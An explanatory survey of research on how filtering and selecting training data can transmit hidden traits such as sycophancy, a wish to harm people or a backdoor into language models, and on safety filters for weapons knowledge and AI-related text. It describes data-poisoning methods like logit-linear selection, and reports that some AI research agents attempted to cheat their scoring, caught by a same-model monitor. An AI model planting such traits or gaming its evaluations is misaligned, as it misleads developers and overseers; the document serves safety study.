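Cloud and colleagues argued that number lists carry a trait only between models with the same base. They also gave a theoretical reason to expect the effect when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student. The cat prompt makes some numbers slightly more likely, probably because of the network's particular weights. A student that starts from the same weights can imitate those numbers through a similar internal change, which also makes it favour cats. In a network with different weights, the same numbers may have no connection with cats.

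Other researchers have tried to locate the signal. One explanation is that the network entangles certain tokens, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated numbers. Another is that the trait comes from a few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when training excluded those positions.

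*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between models with different bases, so a shared base model is not strictly necessary. It also discusses a related experiment, called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions and a judge removes answers that hint at the trait. The remaining data still affected students with other bases. Follow-up work found that this data contained faint traces of the trait that people and language models could often identify. Some of the transfer between unrelated models may therefore come from hints that the judge missed.

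A filter model like CLIP rarely has the same starting weights as its successor. Language models are more likely to share starting weights, for instance when developers use one version of a model to write or judge answers for another version with the same base.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that traits more complex than a harmless love of cats can also transfer, including better letter counting, a backdoor (behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger) and a tendency to hack in tasks where the model acts as an agent. The effect depended on the precise setup, so the study shows that such transfer is possible but not how often it would happen.

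### A biased judge and a neutral writer

Magistrali and colleagues tested whether a biased model can also pass on a trait by choosing between number lists that another model wrote. The student, an ordinary copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number list. The judge was a second copy with a system prompt about loving a particular animal.

The judge never stated an opinion. The researchers calculated how probable each continuation was for the judge with the animal prompt and with a neutral prompt:

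score = log P(continuation | animal prompt) − log P(continuation | neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. The student then trained either on these pairs with DPO or on the chosen answers alone by imitation.

With a judge that loved cats, DPO raised the student's preference for cats 5.5 points above a control student's on the study's measure. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the preference fell 7.9 points below the control's. Both datasets contained the same numbers, so the difference must have come from which answers were marked as chosen. The 13.3-point gap between the two students was about twice the 6.5-point effect of the original method, in which the teacher writes the numbers.

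The judge used by Magistrali and colleagues picked a best and a worst answer from five. There are 20 ways to do this, so each preference pair can carry up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, slightly more than the one bit they describe. Even so, the 30,000 pairs they used for DPO hold at most about 16 kilobytes of choices, roughly the size of a short essay.

The evidence is limited to small effects in one model. The judge and the student had identical weights, which is the most favourable condition for subliminal learning. The test was a multiple-choice question with five animals, and the effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. A second round of judging and training strengthened the effect only in some cases. In practice, judges usually write a verdict, and Magistrali and colleagues have only preliminary results for judges that do.

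### Logit-linear selection

Two of these limits don't apply to Aden-Ali and colleagues' experiment, in which training on ordinary preference pairs made student models from several families answer in Spanish. Like a CLIP filter, their method, logit-linear selection, only chooses which pairs to keep, without changing their answers or labels.

Each pair has a prompt p, a chosen answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The system prompt s describes the trait. The selector's score is:

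w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the selector favours the chosen answer over the rejected one when given the trait prompt, and the second measures the same thing without it. A positive score means the trait prompt makes the selector agree more with the existing label.

In an invented example, a preference pair compares two pieces of advice on storing bread. Without a trait prompt, the selector assigns the chosen answer 3 times the probability of the rejected one. When the selector is prompted to love owls, the ratio rises to 3.3, so the pair's score is log 3.3 − log 3 ≈ 0.10. For a second pair, about train tickets, the ratio falls from 3 to 2.7, which gives a score of about −0.11. The method therefore ranks the bread pair higher, although it has nothing to do with owls.

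One such pair would hardly change a student. To explain why thousands of them do, Aden-Ali and colleagues rely on a regularity in language models. They can approximate the log probability of an answer by multiplying two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and answer together:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Adding a trait prompt shifts the first vector in some direction v. A pair's score then measures how far the difference between its two answers points in that direction:

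w ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r⁺) − ψ(p, r⁻)⟩

About 10,000 dimensions capture most of the structure. In that many dimensions, a random arrow of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.01 in any given direction. If 10,000 such arrows each have a component of 0.01 towards v, those components add up to 100. In any other direction, positive and negative components mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. The calculation is idealised, but it shows how a filter can turn a tiny tendency in each pair into the main thing the pairs have in common.

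The theory also explains why a shared base model matters less here. It assumes that different models represent the same prompts and answers similarly, which seems more plausible for ordinary language than for lists of arbitrary numbers.

According to Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 as the selector to score Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset, and kept the top tenth. They also removed pairs obviously connected to the trait. For an animal, they dropped every example that mentioned it, and for a foreign language, they used only English examples.

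After training, the researchers tested the students without the trait prompt. One student, asked about personal budgeting, warned that large unexpected bills were like an elephant in the bushes. Another student was trained on pairs that came from a prompt about an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity. When asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as a king, it recommended harsh punishment and rewriting history in its own favour.

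*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* repeated the method in September 2026 with a smaller selector, a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. It picked 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, about 3%, for each of two traits, sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) and a wish to harm people. The researchers then trained five students: the selector itself, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Rnj-1. The researchers treat the last four as unrelated to the selector, although OLMo 3 comes from the same developer.

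Both traits increased in all five students, compared with the original models and with students trained on random pairs. This shows that a small selector can influence much larger models from other developers. The researchers cut every answer to its first 20 tokens for both selection and training, so the students acquired the traits from little more than each answer's opening sentence.

### Recovering the hidden prompt

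The same study offers a way to detect such traits before anyone trains on the data. It starts from the number experiment. If a teacher wrote the data with the system prompt s*, one can look for the prompt s that makes the data most probable. On average, the loss of a model with prompt s is:

loss(s) = constant + D(s*, s)

D measures how much the model's answers under the two prompts differ. It is never negative, and under mild conditions it is zero only if the prompts are identical. In theory, one could therefore recover the teacher's prompt from the data. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the researchers developed SALVE to approximate the teacher's prompt.

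SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them, without changing the model, to make the data as probable as possible. These vectors don't correspond to words, so SALVE prompts the model to repeat its system prompt. Because the replies are unreliable, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it keeps the four best drafts, generates 16 possible next sentences for each, and tests all 64 on a sample of the training data.

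On number lists from teacher models with favourite animals, 18 of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered named the right animal. An earlier method that also translates tuned vectors into words named it in 7 of 20, and seven other techniques never did. When the lists were diluted with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which the data began to change a student model.

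For the selected preference pairs, a language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the training would change a student. A second model checked whether any guess matched the trait. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts led to mostly correct guesses, while random pairs led to almost no correct guesses. One recovered prompt described a malevolent AI whose purpose was to make others suffer.

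Other attempts failed, including one with Llama on the sycophancy data, which recovered a prompt that mentioned only a friend recommending a film. A more successful prompt still included an irrelevant remark about carbohydrates. A single prompt may also capture only the strongest effect of a dataset, so a weak but harmful effect could go unnoticed in a large mixture with many effects. The researchers tested SALVE only on data built to carry a trait, so a clean result on ordinary data would not be strong evidence that the data is safe.

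### Is the effect an artefact?

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is robust. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank r is the number of independent directions that addition has in each part of the network, so rank 1 allows only one. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely.

In their experiments, transfer was weak at low and high LoRA ranks and strongest in between. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, so they called it an artefact of LoRA.

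The effect also depended on the student's system prompt. After training on data from a teacher that favored wolves, one student named wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, which identified the model as Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure was 13%, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers switched off the trained addition only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the effect disappeared.

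Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of each training step, for all ranks, which put lower ranks at a disadvantage because they need larger steps in this setup. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, the hump disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

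The effect seems to extend beyond LoRA, because Feng and colleagues got similar results with other kinds of regularisation, meaning techniques that limit how freely a model can adapt to its training data. With penalties on large weight changes, a rank-256 student acquired the trait about as strongly as a rank-8 student trained without them. In logit-linear selection, a stronger DPO penalty for moving away from the original model also increased transfer. This is surprising, because developers might use such techniques to prevent unwanted side effects.

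More data also strengthened the effect. With 500,000 different number lists, students acquired the love of cats at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. The lists had to be different, since at the higher ranks 40 passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800.

Feng and colleagues suggest that regularisation favours simple solutions. A student with enough freedom can memorise the number lists one by one, but one with less freedom, or with too many lists to memorise, may more easily adopt the teacher's preference for cats, because that single change explains all the lists. More complex traits may need a higher rank, though the researchers have only preliminary evidence on those.

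These results refute the claim that subliminal learning exists only because of LoRA, but they leave open how fragile it is in practice. Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that produced the strongest trait, which shows what can happen but overstates what a typical training run would do. They also tested students with the same default system prompt as in training, so their main results don't address Nief and colleagues' point about changing that prompt.

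*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports that two Llama models barely acquired the trait with the standard method, but did acquire it after the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt in both training and testing. The system prompt does seem to matter, as Nief and colleagues found. But a model that appears immune may only need different training, so a developer can't test a dataset on one student and assume that it is safe for another.

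### Transfer without a deliberate trait prompt

In all these experiments, someone chose a trait and built the data to carry it. An attacker could do the same and publish a preference dataset in which every pair looks harmless, so the experiments are good evidence about sabotage. They are weak evidence about ordinary curation, because a quality filter has no prompt about owls or evil rulers, and the slight biases in the pairs it keeps may mostly cancel out.

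The preference data for OLMo 3 offers a more realistic test, because the model's developers were simply trying to make it helpful. Blank and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly. They then objected to its answer in 11 ways, some gentle and some forceful, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer.

| Preference pairs used in training | Correct answers abandoned |
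|---|---|
| None yet | 12% |
| All of OLMo 3's pairs | 32% |
| Only pairs with Qwen3-32B chosen and Qwen3-0.6B rejected | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The pairs contain no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of them are longer conversations, and a user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, the user usually asks the model to update something it missed, and both answers comply.

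The difference between the two models that wrote the answers predicts the result much better. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues made new pairs with 15 combinations of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation between students. Six other training methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers had an effect at least as large as DPO's. Training only to imitate the chosen answers had less than half the effect.

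Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely helped. Logit-linear selection did not find an especially sycophantic subset either, since the examples it chose had little more effect than random ones. The method had worked on Tulu 2.5, where some pairs lean towards a trait and others away from it. The same two models wrote half the data in OLMo 3's pairs, so the bias towards sycophancy is probably spread too evenly for any filter on individual examples to remove it.

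This is good evidence that a trait can spread by accident through data that looks neutral. But it comes mainly from pairs labeled by who wrote each answer, so no model selected anything. The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged are closer to filtering, and training on them alone produced less than half the increase caused by the full dataset. For Tülu 3, an older model whose pairs all came from a similar judging process, preference training slightly reduced sycophancy. When the researchers replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

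Blank and colleagues suggest that the judged pairs have some effect because capable models tend to be more sycophantic and also write the answers that a judge prefers. Selecting for quality therefore also selects for sycophancy. The effect is smaller because many different models supply the winning answers. CLIP filtering similarly favored English captions, although nobody had made language a criterion.

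Developers can check for this kind of transfer before training by measuring a trait in the models that wrote the chosen answers and in those that wrote the rejected ones. If the two groups differ too much, they can change the mix. The check takes few resources, but it covers only the traits they think to measure.

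## Filtering and writing training data for safety

A safety filter may have to remove accurate, well-written text that a quality filter is meant to keep, because a model trained on it could help someone do harm. Developers also select or write text about AI, in the hope that later models trained on it will act like the well-behaved systems it describes. For both tasks, developers often rely on a current model's classifications to determine what counts as dangerous or as good behaviour.

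### Removing knowledge of weapons

Anthropic has tried to keep its models from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons during pretraining. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) tested six ways to find such material. The method that used the most compute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a description of prohibited content and asked it to flag violations. Another trained a much smaller model on labelled examples, and the one that used the least compute searched the text for names from a list.

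The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so it had Claude write some. Claude produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary science exam questions. A version of Claude without safety training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 of 0.96 on these documents, and the small model reached 0.94.

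Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the team scanned it with the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. This made the filter worse, and the model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote for the test. A classifier's test score therefore didn't predict how well it would filter, and neither did CLIP's ImageNet accuracy in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

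With the small model alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly, and the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret. Staff read some of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target. But Chen and colleagues do not report how often the classifier flagged harmless pages or what share of the data they removed. The unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger models.

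### A word list and a cautious classifier

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) documented a similar filter much more fully in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models because anyone can download one and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. They targeted the biology covered by WMDP as a safer stand-in for truly dangerous knowledge.

Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from about 15,000 research papers on these topics. The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. A strict version deletes every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining data. A gentler version runs the flagged documents through a small classifier and keeps those it clears. In the last stage of training, which used higher-quality text, the strict version deleted 9.36% of documents and the gentler one 4.96%.

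The word list caught 98% of the target documents in a test set, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. Llama 3.3 labeled about 75,000 of the flagged web documents and placed only about 11% in the target category. If that share is typical, the strict filter deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents to remove about 1% that belonged in the target category. Another version of the filter, with a much higher classifier threshold, deleted 0.94%. That is close to the 1% estimate, although the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

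Random samples of the text that the gentler filter deleted include a Wikipedia page about a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about making software harder to copy. The filter also deleted Wikipedia's medically useful article on combination antibiotics. O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little, so their classifier deleted any document with a passage that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

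*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. To measure the knowledge the filtering targeted, it removed the WMDP questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Choosing the longest option gives 46% on the original biology questions, so a small change on that test, like the one Anthropic measured, may partly reflect skill at guessing. *Deep Ignorance* also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

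| Filter | Targeted biology, multiple choice | Targeted biology, options not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strict, then gentler in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Without the options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering lowered scores on general tests only slightly, and the model with the gentler last stage even averaged higher than the unfiltered model across four of them. But these tests could hardly reveal everything the filter removed. A model could learn much less about how the pandemic affected sport and trade and still score well on common-sense questions.

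O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the targeted material, the filtered models still had less of that knowledge than the unfiltered one, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. However, a filtered model could still use the information when a prompt supplied it, and no defence they tested withstood retraining combined with such prompts.

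They also tried writing training data by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet fill the research papers with false information. Training on these papers did not clearly work better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the targeted questions. The researchers suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

The lead author, O'Brien (2026), has since become more pessimistic. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* expresses his worry that the paper made filtering look too good, and calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. The team argued in 2025 that anyone able to find dangerous text could read it without a model's help. O'Brien now thinks that argument reflects the chatbot era, since AI agents can do much more of the work.

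Closed developers disclose much less about their filters. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that large companies could afford such filtering but were too secretive for outsiders to know what they do.

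### Filtering single tokens

Deleting whole documents wastes text. If a footballer's biography has one paragraph about knee surgery, a document filter for medicine must either keep that paragraph or delete the whole biography. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, the lead author of the CLIP paper, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They chose medicine because their models were too small to learn much about dangerous subjects.

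Nobody had labelled individual tokens as medical or non-medical, so the researchers created labels using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. Claude models described the features and picked out about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The researchers then used these labels to train a classifier, built on a 224-million-parameter language model, to identify medical tokens from the words on both sides. This context helps with words like "virus", which can refer to biology or to computers. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.894.

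The researchers tried two ways to filter medical tokens. The first lets the new model read a token without learning to predict it, and the second replaces the token with a blank marker. The second was more effective. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both token and document filtering became more effective as the models grew.

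On two medical exams, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. For any given loss of medical knowledge, it also reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

Removing more tokens and training a larger model could compensate for labelling errors, but stricter filtering also hurt performance on everything else. Good labels may become harder to get as models improve. The models that labelled this data were far more capable than the ones trained on it, but developers of frontier models have no far more capable model to label data for their next one.

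The classifier also finds text about medicine, which is not always the text that teaches a model medicine. The researchers note that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English web pages, learned some French from phrases quoted in them. Similarly, text that a classifier labels harmless might still teach a dangerous skill.

### What models read about AI

Safety filters can also shape what a model learns about AI. Web text contains many stories about machines that deceive people or seize power, as well as research papers about these risks. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training on this material makes a model more likely to behave like the machines it describes.

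The researchers trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data without most AI-related text, using a word list that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents for removal. They trained the other two on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic text, which other language models had written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The synthetic text showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

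Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. Each question puts the model being tested in a situation, such as designing its own successor, and offers a safe action and an unsafe one. The synthetic texts covered situations from the article questions but not those from the textbook questions.

| Training data | Unsafe choices, article questions | Unsafe choices, textbook questions |
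|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to situations the synthetic texts had not covered. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models misbehave is weaker than the table suggests. A model choosing at random would pick the unsafe action half the time, so the 45% rate for ordinary data may mean that the model had no clear preference. Adding stories of bad behaviour made no difference on the textbook questions.

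The improvement persisted after all four models trained further on the same conversations and preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. Most of the benefit also appeared when Tice and colleagues added the synthetic texts only in the last 1% of pretraining, so developers could try the method on an existing model.

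Average scores on seven capability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding the texts throughout pretraining lowered accuracy on a test of physical common sense from 66% to 55%, while adding them late lowered the MMLU score from 53% to 47%. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per version, so chance may explain some of these changes. Their questions also test which of two actions a small model picks, and a capable agent may act differently during a long task.

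### When bad examples help

One result in the same study seems to contradict the rest. The model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI made the most unsafe choices before later training, but afterward it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary data.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same reversal with toxic language. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4, a cleaned web dataset, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 100.

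| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data only | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it with less effect on the model's other behaviour. They found some support for this: simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity recognised toxic text more accurately in a model trained on 4chan data.

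For most treatments, the benefit was largest when 4chan supplied about 10% of the data, and it shrank as the share rose. Strong steering cut toxicity even more but noticeably worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. The best share could be very different for a large model. A developer who skips the later treatment would release a more toxic model.

A developer who compared filters only before later training would therefore have rejected the 4chan data, although it eventually led to less toxic models. The same comparison might wrongly favour a filter that leaves a model hard to train. In the token-filtering study, the researchers taught their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. Models trained without medical tokens learned this better than unfiltered models, but those trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

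Rathi and Radford think their models refused well because they only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, since an insult may contain only ordinary words. They also found, as their explanation predicts, that the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to teach them different rules for the two subjects.

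O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning dangerous technical knowledge because that knowledge consists of precise facts from a small number of documents. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are, in their account, general tendencies that a model can acquire from almost any text, and the model may need bad examples to learn what to avoid.

This distinction fits most of the evidence, but it remains a hypothesis based on experiments with different models and tests. Removing text about AI did reduce the tendency to make unsafe choices before later training. The most helpful synthetic texts often showed an AI considering the unsafe action before rejecting it, so the models trained on them had seen bad options as well as good behaviour.

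### Claude proposes the training data

In these experiments, researchers chose what to add or remove, and models applied their choices. Claude made more of those choices itself in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that Anthropic released in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

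Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and the data for it, and trained the target model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests of the fault, and the agent used the scores to plan its next attempt. The score for each test was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had covered:

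share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one test. The program also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

The researchers barred the agents from copying Claude's behaviour into the target model or generating data with a larger model. Claude therefore designed the data but did not write most of it. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude often steered the target model as it generated these answers, to get cleaner examples.

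According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For deception, the average over several runs was 85%, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and Claude's figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

Optimising for public tests may improve little else, as with the tuned DataComp filters, so for each of the ten faults, the researchers hid one test from the agents. The top method beat the original model on all ten hidden tests. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used. When an agent optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

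Anthropic also tried the approach on a model close to a commercial release. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods. The best method closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, and used just over 2,000 training examples built from simple templates or public datasets. A less capable model can therefore find useful alignment data for a stronger one, at least for faults that existing tests can measure.

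That condition is the study's main limitation. Anthropic acknowledges that some faults are too rare or too new for a test to exist, and that the accepted methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work, or 2.4%. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents used. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model's reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts. But a monitor and an agent based on the same model may share blind spots.

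### Judging items one at a time

Most safety filters score each document or passage separately and remove those rated dangerous. In an October 2026 stress test, Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found that the effect of training examples can depend on what they are mixed with, so a filter that scores each example separately can miss that effect.

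CLIP filtering also scores each image-caption pair separately. A photograph of a hotel gets the same score whether the dataset already contains ten such photographs or ten million, and a Telugu caption scores no higher for being one of the last in its language. Thousands of individually defensible filtering decisions can therefore produce a poor dataset. Hong and colleagues discovered the shift towards English only by counting captions across the pool.

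Some selection methods, including MetaCLIP and JEST, do take other items into account when selecting each one. But they are designed to improve training data in general, and a safety filter would have to identify which combinations are harmful. Subliminal learning shows that reading the data is not enough to find these combinations, and removing suspicious items barely reduced sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiments.

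Training a model on the whole mixture and testing its behaviour is the more reliable check, but it takes a lot of computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip. Their late-stage method trained an existing model on only a billion more tokens, less than 0.2% of the number used in full training. A developer could use such short runs to compare candidate mixtures, as long as each model also goes through the planned later training before testing.
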